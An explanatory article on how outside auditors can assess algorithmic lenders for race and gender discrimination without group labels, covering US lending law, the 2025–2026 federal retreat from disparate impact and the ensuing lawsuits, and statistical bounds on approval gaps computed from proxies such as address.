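# Auditing an algorithmic lender for discrimination without data on race or gender

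## What an approval rule does and what an outside auditor sees

Algorithmic lenders use statistical models instead of loan officers to decide who gets credit and at what price. The practice is now common in US consumer finance. Upstart, an online marketplace through which more than 100 banks and credit unions make personal and car loans, reported in February 2026 that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side. Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, whether a model or a loan officer makes the decision.

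Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) observe in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that credit card and auto lenders must show that they do not discriminate by race, but may not ask applicants their race. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or academic researcher, therefore often gets a file that lists approvals, denials and financial details but not race or gender. How much the auditor can learn from this file depends on how they define discrimination and what else the lender provides.

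### One application from start to finish

Suppose Dana wants to borrow $10,000 over three years to pay off her credit cards. She fills in an online form with her name, address, income and employer. The lender then pulls her credit file, a credit bureau's record of her past and current debts. Under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, her application is complete once the lender has everything it regularly obtains and considers for that kind of loan (eCFR, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2003, the Federal Reserve's version of the rules). Upstart's platform follows much the same order: an online application, verification of what the applicant entered, then underwriting, which means judging the risk of a loan and deciding whether to make it.

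Underwriting uses a risk model, a formula that predicts whether an applicant will default. Developers fit the formula to data on past borrowers, using what the lender knew about each borrower at the time of application and whether they repaid. It can be a short table of points or a machine-learning model with thousands of inputs. Suppose Dana's risk score is an 8% chance of default and the lender's cut-off is 10%. Dana gets her loan, and an applicant at 11% is denied. The "approval rule" is the whole procedure that takes an applicant's data and produces an approval or denial, including any side conditions such as a minimum income.

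The lender also uses the score to set the interest rate. Take a simplified loan that falls due in one payment after a year, with nothing recovered if the borrower defaults. If p is the chance of default, r the return the lender wants and i the interest rate, the lender needs (1 − p)(1 + i) = 1 + r. With p at 8% and r at 7%, the interest rate is 16.3%. With p at 4% and r at 6%, it is 10.4%. The two cases use different values of r because lenders may want a higher return for bearing more risk. A mistaken score can therefore cost Dana money even if she clears the cut-off. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a large US platform for unsecured personal loans that fully automated both approval and pricing. The platform's target return rose with risk, which it measured as the share of the principal it expected to lose. That share depends on when a borrower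 stops paying as well as on whether she does.

Not every application is simply approved or denied. If Dana asks for $10,000 and turns down the lender's offer of $4,000, the outcome is an adverse action under Regulation B, the same category as a flat refusal. An auditor has to decide how to code such cases before computing an approval rate.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. The FDIC's *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2024), a chapter of the bank regulator's examination manual, describes a lender that offered a credit card with a limit of up to $750 to applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 to applicants over 30. The CFPB's *§ 1002.4 General rules*, part of the version of Regulation B that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau maintains for most lenders, makes disparate treatment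 illegal whether or not the lender consciously intends to discriminate. A scoring model that used race as an input would be a clear case. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule that amended the regulation in April 2026, leaves age as the only protected characteristic that a statistically sound scoring system may use as a variable, but the system may not count old age against an applicant.

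Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient business justification. US credit regulation also calls this the effects test. The FDIC manual gives the example of a lender that makes no home loans under $60,000. The minimum applies to everyone, but it disproportionately excludes minority applicants because of their incomes or the value of houses where they live. This disparity alone does not prove a violation. The lender can argue that the minimum serves a real business need, but the policy may still be illegal if another would serve the same need with less discriminatory effect. According to Coots and colleagues, courts have accepted only one business objective, creditworthiness, as a justification for disparities in lending outcomes.

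That manual dates from December 2024, and federal agencies have since moved away from disparate impact. The FDIC deleted all references to it the following year, according to *FDIC removes disparate impact references from exam manual* (2025), a notice from the bankers' trade group ICBA. In a 2026 rule, the CFPB held that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the rule, notes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that disparate-impact claims remain available for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and that some state laws may allow them for other credit. The question is also before the courts, and Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the latest suit was filed on October 29, 2026. An auditor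 still has reason to look for unequal effects, but whether they break federal law outside housing is in dispute.

### How a rule without race produces a gap

Chen and colleagues give a toy example with 200 applicants from two groups, a and b. The lender approves everyone with a high income, denies everyone with a low income, and does not know anyone's group.

| | Group a | Group b | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
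| High income | 70 people | 30 people | All approved |
| Low income | 30 people | 70 people | All denied |

The rule approves 70% of applicants in group a and 30% in group b. This difference of 40 percentage points is the *approval gap*, known in the technical literature as demographic disparity. It arises only because income and group are correlated among these applicants. Deleting race from the inputs removes one way to discriminate but does not change the gap.

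Five letters make it easier to be exact about such cases. D is the decision, 1 for approval and 0 for denial. A is the applicant's group label, meaning recorded race, ethnicity or gender. X stands for the inputs to the approval rule, and Z for proxy variables such as surname and address, from which an auditor might estimate a missing A. Y is repayment, 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. (Chen and colleagues write Y for the decision, which can confuse a reader who goes to the original.) Here are four invented applicants as they might appear in an auditor's file:

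| Applicant | X: monthly income | X: share of income going to debt | Z: surname, neighborhood | A: group | D | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,200 | 18% | Miller, Northside | | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | $3,100 | 41% | Garcia, Eastside | | 0 | unknown |
| 3 | $4,400 | 25% | Washington, Eastside | | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | $2,900 | 38% | Miller, Eastside | | 0 | unknown |

The auditor's data has no values for A, the applicant's race or gender. It also lacks Y, the repayment outcome, for applicants who never got a loan, since they had nothing to repay or default on. The model's inputs X and the proxies Z can overlap. An address, for example, is a proxy for race, and a lender may also use it as a model input.

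### Four questions an auditor might ask

Whether the rule used race or gender depends on its inputs. If a program computes D from X, and X contains no group label, then the rule did not use the label, and anyone who can read the program can confirm it. Proxies make this harder. A lender that scored surnames because of what they reveal about ethnicity would effectively be using ethnicity. Even the CFPB's 2026 rule prohibits neutral criteria that work as proxies when someone designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people by group.

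Whether approval rates differ by group is a matter of outcomes, whatever the inputs were. In symbols the approval gap is

P(D = 1 | A = a) − P(D = 1 | A = b),

where the vertical bar means "among applicants with". Auditors often report a ratio of the two rates instead, the adverse impact ratio. In the toy example it is 30/70, or about 0.43. Coots and colleagues describe this ratio as the most common way of assessing algorithmic lenders, and also warn that a low approval rate may reflect lower creditworthiness in the group and no discrimination at all.

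So an auditor may prefer to compare approval rates among equally creditworthy people. If creditworthiness depended only on income, the toy lender would pass, because it treats both groups alike at each income level. A second example from Chen and colleagues shows that this comparison can give the opposite result from the raw gap. The applicants are the same 200, but the lender approves 70% of group a and 80% of group b at high incomes, and 20% and 30% at low incomes. Group a's overall rate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%, and group b's is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 30% = 45%. Group a's overall rate is ten points higher even though the lender favors b by ten points at each income level, because most of group b has a low income.

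"Equally creditworthy" can mean having the same inputs, the same risk score, or the same true chance of repaying, and these can differ. If a model overestimates risk for women but not for men, a woman is more likely to repay than a man with the same score, and comparing people by score will hide the error. Coots and colleagues found evidence that underwriting on the platform they audited overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers, even though it excluded race and gender.

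To determine whether race or gender caused a denial, an auditor has to compare the decision with the one the applicant would have received if their race or gender had been different. The narrowest version of this comparison measures the *direct effect*, which is the change in the decision if only the group label seen by the decision-maker changed and every other input stayed the same. For a rule that takes no group label, the direct effect is zero by construction.

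A lender can use gender in its decisions without gender causing a particular denial. Suppose a lender adds five percentage points to every woman's estimated chance of default and denies anyone whose estimate is above 10%. It uses gender in assessing every woman, but a woman whose estimate was 40% before the addition would have been denied anyway, so gender did not cause her denial. Race can also contribute to a denial without being an input. It may have shaped an applicant's income or where she lives long before she applied, and the lender may then deny her because of her income. Whether the lender should be held responsible for that is a legal and moral question that data cannot settle.

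### What "identified" means

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the distribution of the observed data determines its value, so that unlimited data of the same kind would reveal it exactly. A lender's overall approval rate is identified from its decisions. An auditor can estimate it roughly from 200 decisions and very accurately from two million, and the estimate approaches the true rate as the number of decisions grows.

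When the group column is blank, the data may not determine the approval gap. In the example of the income-only lender, an auditor might know that half the applicants belong to each group and that half of all applicants got loans, but not which applicants belong to which group. If p_a and p_b are the two groups' approval rates, then ½p_a + ½p_b = ½, so the rates add up to 100%. The true rates, 70% and 30%, satisfy this equation, but so do 50% and 50%, which leave no gap, and 30% and 70%, which reverse it. Another million applications of the same kind would confirm that half get loans but would not help the auditor choose among these pairs.

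This is not the familiar trouble with small samples, which more data cures. The auditor needs data of another kind, or an assumption that links the decisions to the missing labels. (Sometimes the data confine the answer to a range without fixing it, and the ends of that range are its bounds.)

### Levels of access

What other kinds of data the auditor can get varies a great deal from one audit to the next.

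| Access | What the auditor gains | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | D | The overall approval rate, but nothing about groups |
| Names and addresses | Z | A rough approval gap, from each applicant's estimated chance of belonging to each group |
| All model inputs | X | Whether a group label was an input, and which applicants looked alike to the model |
| Repayment records | Y, for loans the lender made | Whether borrowers repaid as often as the model predicted |
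| Test cases | D for applications the auditor makes up | Whether changing one detail changes the decision |
| True group labels | A | The approval gap, by subtraction |

These kinds of access are not cumulative. An advocacy group with no records may still be able to submit made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's name, while a regulator may hold every input but no labels. True labels, where they exist, are enough to measure the approval gap, but comparing equally creditworthy people also requires X and preferably Y. Repayment records cover only people whom the lender approved and who then took the loan, so if the rule wrongly turned away good borrowers, there is no proof that they would have repaid.

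Coots and colleagues had unusually deep but incomplete access to the platform's data. They received data on 79,251 loans made in 2019 with monthly repayments, and on a separate set of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 that included denials. For both sets, they had every variable the platform used to estimate default risk. They had no true labels for race or gender, only the platform's estimates of race from names and addresses and of gender from first names. The platform also withheld its own risk score, so they trained a substitute model on the same inputs and tested that model for errors.

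## What US lending rules let auditors collect and prove

A US company that makes personal loans generally cannot ask applicants their race, and the few exceptions rarely help an outside auditor. A gap in approval rates between groups is also less likely to lead to a federal case than it was two years ago, because several federal agencies have stopped bringing cases based on unequal effects.

### Why the group label is missing

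The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a section of Regulation B, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, with a few exceptions. The reasoning is that lenders who don't know an applicant's race will find it harder to discriminate by race. The Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 revision of the regulation, kept this ban for credit other than mortgages.

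The ban does not cover age, so an auditor's file may well contain it. A lender may also invite applicants to choose a title such as Ms. or Mr., provided that the form says the choice is optional, and this gives the lender a partial record of gender. A personal-loan company may not ask about race, even in an optional question like those on many job applications, because the regulation allows voluntary answers only as part of a collection that it specifically permits.

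Lenders may ask applicants their race and sex in some cases, including for a self-test, a study the lender designs specifically to check its own compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they don't have to answer, and that federal law forbids it to discriminate based on their answer or their refusal. If it plans to fill in missing answers from appearance or surname, it must tell them that too.

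The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of a lender's self-test privileged, so neither a government agency nor an applicant can obtain them to prove a violation of the Act. In return, the lender must correct any likely violation the test reveals. The lender can share the results with an auditor it has hired, but it loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of them to an agency, an applicant or the public. This gives a lender that has collected group labels this way a good reason to keep them from independent researchers.

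The privilege covers only new information, such as survey answers or the results of fictitious applications, and not statistical analysis of existing loan files. A lender that estimates its past applicants' race and compares approval rates may therefore be creating evidence that can be used against it, unless another protection, such as attorney–client privilege, applies.

Regulation B also lets a lender collect group labels if a court or enforcement agency requires them, by order or agreement, to monitor the lender's compliance with federal or state law. State attorneys general count as enforcement agencies for this purpose, so a settlement with a state could oblige a personal-loan company to start asking about race.

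Lenders also have less scope to collect data on race through special purpose credit programs, which offer loans to people who would otherwise struggle to get them. Lenders could once ask about race to decide who qualified. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, an overview of Regulation B, these programs can no longer select participants by race, color, national origin or sex under the agency's April 2026 rule. NCLC specifies that the change applies to programs run by for-profit lenders.

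### Mortgages, small businesses and the European approach

Mortgages are an exception to the general ban on asking applicants about race and sex. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender must ask for the ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age of anyone who applies for a loan to buy or refinance a main home. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act separately requires the lenders it covers to collect and report ethnicity, race and sex. The instructions for that collection, in the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003*, say that the lender must ask but cannot require an answer.

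When a mortgage applicant declines to give their ethnicity, race or sex, Regulation B requires the lender to note it as far as possible from appearance or surname. The lender can't see the applicant in an online application without video. The group labels in mortgage data are therefore a mix of applicants' own answers, loan officers' guesses and some blanks. An auditor can still use them to calculate approval rates by group, which can't be done directly with the records of a typical credit card or car lender.

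The rules for small-business credit are due to become more like those for mortgages. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress told lenders to collect the race, ethnicity and sex of business owners who apply for credit. KPMG (2026) notes that the CFPB's 2023 rule implementing this requirement has faced litigation and postponed deadlines. The CFPB issued a revised version on May 1, 2026, and lenders have until January 1, 2028, to comply.

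The revised version exempts merchant cash advances (money paid up front in return for a share of future sales), agricultural loans and very small transactions. It also drops the requirement to report prices and reasons for denial. Auditors will be able to use these data to see whether Black-owned firms get fewer approvals, but not whether they pay more or what reasons lenders gave for rejecting them.

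European Union law also restricts the use of such data, but to protect privacy. The General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of "high-risk" systems, which include models that score people's creditworthiness. Developers may process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not give anyone else access to the sensitive data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to companies that use AI systems.

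This exception resembles the American self-test in one respect that matters here. Both let a company look for bias in its own model, and both discourage or forbid it from handing the labels to an outsider. (Gender is not among the EU's specially protected categories, so only the ordinary data-protection rules apply to it.)

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

Disparate-impact law grew out of employment cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court held that they violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, regardless of the company's intent. In 1977 the Federal Reserve added the same idea to Regulation B as the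 effects test.

The regulation's official commentary pointed to the burdens of proof that Congress wrote into law for employment cases in 1991. Under these rules, a plaintiff in a lending case must first identify a particular practice and prove that it causes a disparity between groups. The lender must then prove that the practice meets a legitimate business need. If the lender proves this, the plaintiff can still win by proving that the lender could meet the same need about as well with a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning another model or policy with a smaller disparity.

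In the earlier example of 200 applicants, the lender approved everyone with a high income and nobody else. A plaintiff would have to prove the 40-point approval gap, using group labels or good estimates of them, and trace it to the income requirement. The lender would want to show that people with low incomes default more often. It may have trouble doing so from loans made under this policy, because none went to people with low incomes. It would need repayment data from other lenders or from a period when its policy was looser.

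Suppose the lender finds such data, and the plaintiff responds with a model that also uses on-time rent payments. Her model approves 65% of group a and 50% of group b without a higher default rate, so the gap falls from 40 points to 15. She has a strong candidate for a less discriminatory alternative, but to build it she needed applicants' financial data and repayment records, most of which the lender holds. She would probably have to get past a motion to dismiss before a court made the lender hand them over.

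Machine learning makes it harder for a plaintiff to take the first step, identifying the practice that causes a disparity. A diploma requirement is one practice, but a model with thousands of inputs could count as one practice or thousands. The 1991 employment law lets a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process if she can show that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. A credit plaintiff could argue that a complex model fits this description. She would still have to point to a policy that causes the disparity, because the Supreme Court said in a 2015 housing case, *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project*, that a statistical disparity alone is not enough.

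### What federal agencies stopped accepting

The CFPB changed its enforcement policy in April 2025, when its chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta, told staff not to pursue bias or redlining cases "based solely on statistical evidence" or stray remarks (*2025 Supervision and Enforcement Priorities*, 2025). (Redlining means denying credit to particular neighborhoods on a discriminatory basis.) The agency would pursue only cases with proven intentional racial discrimination and identified victims. An approval gap is statistical evidence and doesn't identify a victim, so it could not support a case by itself.

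Other parts of the memo matter for algorithmic lenders, many of which are not banks. Paoletta told supervisors to cut their examinations and other supervisory events by half and to concentrate on the largest banks. More than 60% of the agency's supervision had gone to nonbanks, and he wanted to return that share to its 2012 level of 30%. He also listed peer-to-peer lending platforms as a low priority.

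A week after the memo, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB then proposed to remove the effects test from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposing the change, and adopted the rule as proposed. It published the final rule on April 22, 2026 (91 Fed. Reg. 21,620), and the rule took effect on July 21.

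Besides removing the effects test, the CFPB deleted a comment warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be challenged because of their effects. Disparate treatment, including the deliberate use of proxies for race, remains illegal.

Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate the racial makeup of their applicants to check their own compliance. The CFPB, which had used such estimates itself, including against the auto lender Ally Bank, declined, saying that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also declined to say whether statistical imbalances alone can establish disparate treatment, and left that to the courts. So the 2025 memo limits the cases the CFPB will bring without limiting the evidence a judge may accept from a private plaintiff.

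Then in August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act against many nonbank lenders, also ended its disparate-impact enforcement, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

### The argument over the Act's wording

The CFPB bases its position on the statute's text. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a civil-rights law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and when this reading fits the law's purpose. The employment statute has such language, since it covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" someone's status as an employee. So does the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race.

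The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no comparable phrase. It forbids creditors from discriminating against applicants "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB reads this as referring to the reason for an action. One clause of the age-discrimination statute has a similarly plain ban, and in a 2005 case the Supreme Court justices agreed that the clause does not cover disparate impact.

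NCLC replies that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, and that Congress wrote the credit law with *Griggs* in mind. This point is easy to overstate.

The CFPB points out that the opinion used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably, so the phrase does not clearly signal a concern with effects.

The opponents have a better argument in the Fair Housing Act's section on lending. Section 805 forbids discrimination "because of race" in real-estate-related transactions, which include mortgages. It doesn't mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* that it allows disparate-impact claims. If a plain ban on discrimination covers unequal effects in mortgage lending, it is hard to see why one wouldn't cover them in credit generally.

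The CFPB answers that the Court said little about why section 805 qualifies, and that the section contains a kind of exemption the credit law lacks. It lets real-estate appraisers consider factors other than race. Appraisers would not need this exemption if only intentional discrimination were illegal, which suggests Congress believed the section also covered unintentional discrimination. The exemptions in the credit law, by contrast, permit things that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as considering age in a sound scoring system.

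This is a real difference, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it first wrote section 805, so the exemption is evidence of what a later Congress assumed. The CFPB gives little weight to that kind of evidence when opponents offer it for the credit law, such as Congress's rejection of bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have restricted that law to intentional discrimination.

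Legislative history favors the opponents more clearly. A 1976 Senate report said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices, and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB acknowledges this statement but holds that the report cannot supply what the statute leaves out. Opponents also cite the Act's punitive damages provision, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional, and infer that some violations must be unintentional. The CFPB responds that the provision may distinguish only between degrees of intent, such as purposeful and reckless conduct.

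The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact in credit, although NCLC speaks of 50 years of consistent authority. Two federal appeals courts have found that the Act does, without much analysis of its text, and the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the question.

Many commenters told the CFPB that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated lending, where intent is especially hard to prove. A developer who never gave a model any group labels can honestly deny intending to discriminate, even if the model produces a large gap between groups. The CFPB replied that liability could burden AI developers and hold back models that would extend credit to more people. It also worried that lenders would adjust their policies by race to avoid lawsuits, which could violate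 the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Critics noted that the proposal gave no example of a lender adjusting its policies this way.

### The lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. Two of the plaintiffs are private fair-lending consultancies, according to the law firm Orrick's summary of the complaint, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the agency ignored required procedures, and that the appointment of its acting director was invalid.

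They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so the rule is in force. Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog, reports that Judge Beryl Howell set a schedule for written arguments that runs until January 12, 2027. The blog predicts that the losing side will appeal and that the case will eventually reach the Supreme Court, where the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

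The second suit, which Rouzer announced in October, is before a federal court in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations. NCLC is one of the two organizations representing them, so its commentary on the rule comes from a participant in the litigation.

An applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without waiting for either case, but she would have to persuade the judge that the CFPB has misread the Act. The judge need not defer to the CFPB's reading, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that courts interpret statutes for themselves.

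### Where unequal effects still count

Disparate-impact claims are more secure under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court has ruled that the Act covers them. NCLC explains that the Act applies to any loan secured by a home, and also to loans used to improve or maintain one. If Dana applied for an unsecured $10,000 loan, the Act would apply to the lender's decision if she wanted the money to replace her roof, but not if she wanted it to pay off her credit cards. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but it cannot overturn the Court's interpretation of the statute.

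For credit cards, car loans and most personal loans, an auditor has to look to state law. According to NCLC, every state except Mississippi has a statute against credit discrimination, though not all these statutes cover disparate impact. NCLC singles out California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York for their strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there.

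In September 2026, fourteen attorneys general took a common position on disparate impact. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* states that federal and state civil-rights law still imposes liability for unjustified disparate impacts, and that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. It includes getting a loan among the opportunities these laws protect, and recommends data collection as one way for organizations to check their practices. The guidance creates no new obligations, but it matters in practice because these officials can investigate lenders, and Regulation B allows a lender to collect group labels under an agreement with one of them.

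A national lender may therefore have to keep measuring its approval gap even if the CFPB wins in court. Several industry commenters who supported the federal rule made this point.

### Matching the audit question to the legal claim

The four questions from the previous section do different work in court. The table shows which of them each claim depends on.

| Legal claim | What the auditor has to find out | Data needed |
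|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment: race or gender is an input | Whether the approval rule used race or gender | The program and its inputs, X |
| Disparate treatment: a deliberate proxy | Whether the rule used race or gender through a substitute, and whether someone intended this | X, and records of why the lender chose the input |
| Disparate treatment: similar applicants fared differently | Whether equally creditworthy applicants had equal approval rates and, if not, whether race or gender was the cause | D, X, and A or an estimate of it |
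| Disparate impact: the plaintiff's opening case | Whether approval rates differ by group, and which practice produces the gap | D, X, and A or an estimate of it |
| Disparate impact: the lender's justification | Whether the practice helps to identify creditworthy applicants | X and Y |
| Disparate impact: a less discriminatory alternative | Whether approval rates would differ less under another model that predicts repayment about as well | X, Y, and A or an estimate of it |

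A disparate-impact plaintiff has to show that a practice caused the gap between groups, but not that race caused any particular person's denial, which is much harder to establish from loan records. Under the CFPB's reading, the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims, so a plaintiff without direct evidence of intent has to argue from comparisons between similar applicants.

An auditor with the model's inputs may find that a variable closely tracks race and adds little to the prediction of default. This is reason to suspect a deliberate proxy, but the inputs don't show why a developer included the variable. Emails and model documentation are more likely to show the reason. A state attorney general can subpoena these records, but an academic researcher usually can't.

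## What decisions and non-sensitive data can determine about approval gaps

An auditor without group labels can still use a lender's files to rule out some approval gaps. In *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) worked out exactly which gaps remain possible when an auditor combines a lender's decisions with outside data, such as census figures on who lives where. The remaining range often includes both a large gap and no gap.

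### Totals alone

Suppose a lender approved 60 of every 100 applicants. The auditor knows from an outside source that 30 of every 100 applicants belong to group b and the rest to group a, but has no information about how the loans were divided between the groups.

If all 60 loans went to members of group a, its approval rate was 60/70, or 86%, and group b's was zero, so the approval gap was +86 percentage points. If instead all 30 members of b got loans, the other 30 loans went to the 70 members of a, whose approval rate was 43%, and the gap was −57 points. Gaps between these extremes are also possible. Neither extreme is likely for a real lender, but both are consistent with the totals, so the auditor can't even tell which group had the higher approval rate.

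### Group shares by area

To do better, the auditor needs data that links decisions to groups. Credit bureaus can't supply this directly. *Debt in America* (Braga, McKernan and colleagues, 2025) uses bureau records on more than 10 million people, and those records contain no information about race or ethnicity. But the lender has its applicants' addresses, and the census publishes the racial makeup of each area.

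The auditor has two datasets. One contains decisions (D) and proxies (Z), the other contains group labels (A) and the same proxies, and the auditor can't match individuals across them. The auditor can learn what share of applicants in an area got loans and what share belong to group a, but not what share of the area's group a applicants got loans.

The *Fréchet–Hoeffding inequality* limits the overlap. If a share p of people have one characteristic and a share q have another, the share with both is at least p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p and q. For applicants with proxy value z, it reads

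max{0, P(D=1 | Z=z) + P(A=a | Z=z) − 1} ≤ P(D=1, A=a | Z=z) ≤ min{P(D=1 | Z=z), P(A=a | Z=z)}.

The idea is much older than its name. The logician George Boole suggested it in 1854, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). In 1953, the sociologists Duncan and Davis applied it to area-level data, much as a lending auditor would.

Here is an example with two areas of 100 applicants each.

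| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Group b | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Approved | 70 | 40 | 110 |

In area 1 the lender approved 70 people. Only 20 people there belong to group b, so group a received at least 50 of the approvals and possibly all 70. In area 2 the lender approved 40 people. Group a has only 30 members there, so it received at most 30 of the approvals and possibly none. Across both areas, group a received between 50 and 100 of the 110 approvals, and group b received the rest.

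| | Approvals to group a, area 1 | Approvals to group a, area 2 | Group a's rate | Group b's rate | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible gap | 50 | 0 | 45% | 67% | −21 points |
| Same rate for both groups in each area | 56 | 12 | 62% | 47% | +15 points |
| Highest possible gap | 70 | 30 | 91% | 11% | +80 points |

The bounds are therefore −21 and +80. They are the tightest possible with these data, because the auditor's two datasets would look the same under each row of the table. Without the split by area, the gap for the same 200 applicants could be anywhere from −82 to +100, so using the addresses removes nearly half the range.

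Kallus and colleagues prove that the same method works for any number of areas, or for any other proxy. To find the highest gap, the auditor assigns group a as many approvals as the inequality permits at each value of Z, then adds them up. Each approval assigned to a is one fewer for b, so this also minimizes b's total. To find the lowest gap, the auditor assigns a as few approvals as the inequality permits at each value of Z.

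These calculations assume that the group shares are correct. If 80% of area 1's residents belong to group a but only 60% of its loan applicants do, the true bounds are −39 and +82, and an auditor who used the residents' figure would report too narrow a range. The method requires the census shares within each area to hold for the people who applied, but the mix of areas can differ between the census and the lender's data.

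### Why a larger file doesn't help

Two million applicants in the same proportions would still leave the bounds at −21 and +80, because the auditor knows only the row and column totals of each area's two-by-two table (group a or b, approved or denied). Those totals leave one cell in each table undetermined. More applicants from the same area don't determine that cell, and a third area would add another undetermined cell.

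A little algebra shows how good the proxies would have to be. Within an area, the uncertainty about group a's approvals, as a share of all applicants there, equals the smallest of four shares: approved, denied, group a and group b. In area 1 the smallest is group b, at 20%, and in area 2 it is group a, at 30%. The width of the whole range is the average of these figures over all applicants, here 25%, multiplied by

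1/P(A=a) + 1/P(A=b).

With 110 and 90 people in the two groups the multiplier is about 4.04, which gives a width of 101 points.

A proxy can classify individuals very accurately and still leave a small minority's approval rate uncertain. Suppose the groups are the same size and 95% of the people in each neighborhood belong to a single group. An auditor who guessed each applicant's group from the address would be right 95% of the time. If every neighborhood's approval rate is between 5% and 95%, the range of possible approval gaps is 5% × 4, or 20 points wide. If group b makes up only 10% of applicants, the multiplier rises to about 11, and the same accuracy leaves a range of 56 points.

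More detailed proxies can narrow the bounds on the approval gap. Splitting areas into blocks, or adding another variable that both datasets contain, never widens the bounds, provided the group shares remain accurate.

Tabri (2026), in *Sharp Fréchet-Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation*, shows that a researcher who knows the population totals for several characteristics can also learn from records in which some of those characteristics are missing. The pattern of missing items divides people into types, and the researcher can learn something about each type by subtracting the recorded values from the known totals. In one example about income in three generations of a family, the highest possible share of families in the poorest fifth in all three generations falls from 20% to 11.25%, although no record shows two generations' incomes together. A lender with some voluntary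 group labels and some decisions might be able to use the same method.

### When the gap is identified

Kallus and colleagues also prove that, with two groups and no further assumptions, the range shrinks to a single number only if, at essentially every value of Z, either everyone belongs to the same group or everyone gets the same decision. Z meets this condition if it perfectly predicts group or fully determines the decision. If Z leaves both uncertain for any appreciable share of applicants, the data cannot determine the gap exactly.

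The alternative is to make an assumption about the free cells, usually that decision and group are independent given the proxies. Both groups then have the same approval rate within each area. In the two-area example, the lender would have approved 70% of each group in area 1 and 40% of each in area 2, and the gap would be 15 points.

It is odd for an auditor to assume that neighbors of different groups are approved at the same rate, because this attributes the whole gap to where people live and rules out a difference the auditor may be hoping to detect. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, call the assumption unsound in most fair-lending work, because race is correlated with approval through economic differences that surname and address don't fully capture.

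*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit bureau records to census and tax data and found that average credit scores in 2020 were 719 for white people, 670 for Hispanic people and 621 for Black people. Family income does not account for the difference. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th. These national figures don't prove that scores differ by race within a neighborhood, but it would be surprising if a lender that relies on credit files approved Black and white applicants equally often in every neighborhood.
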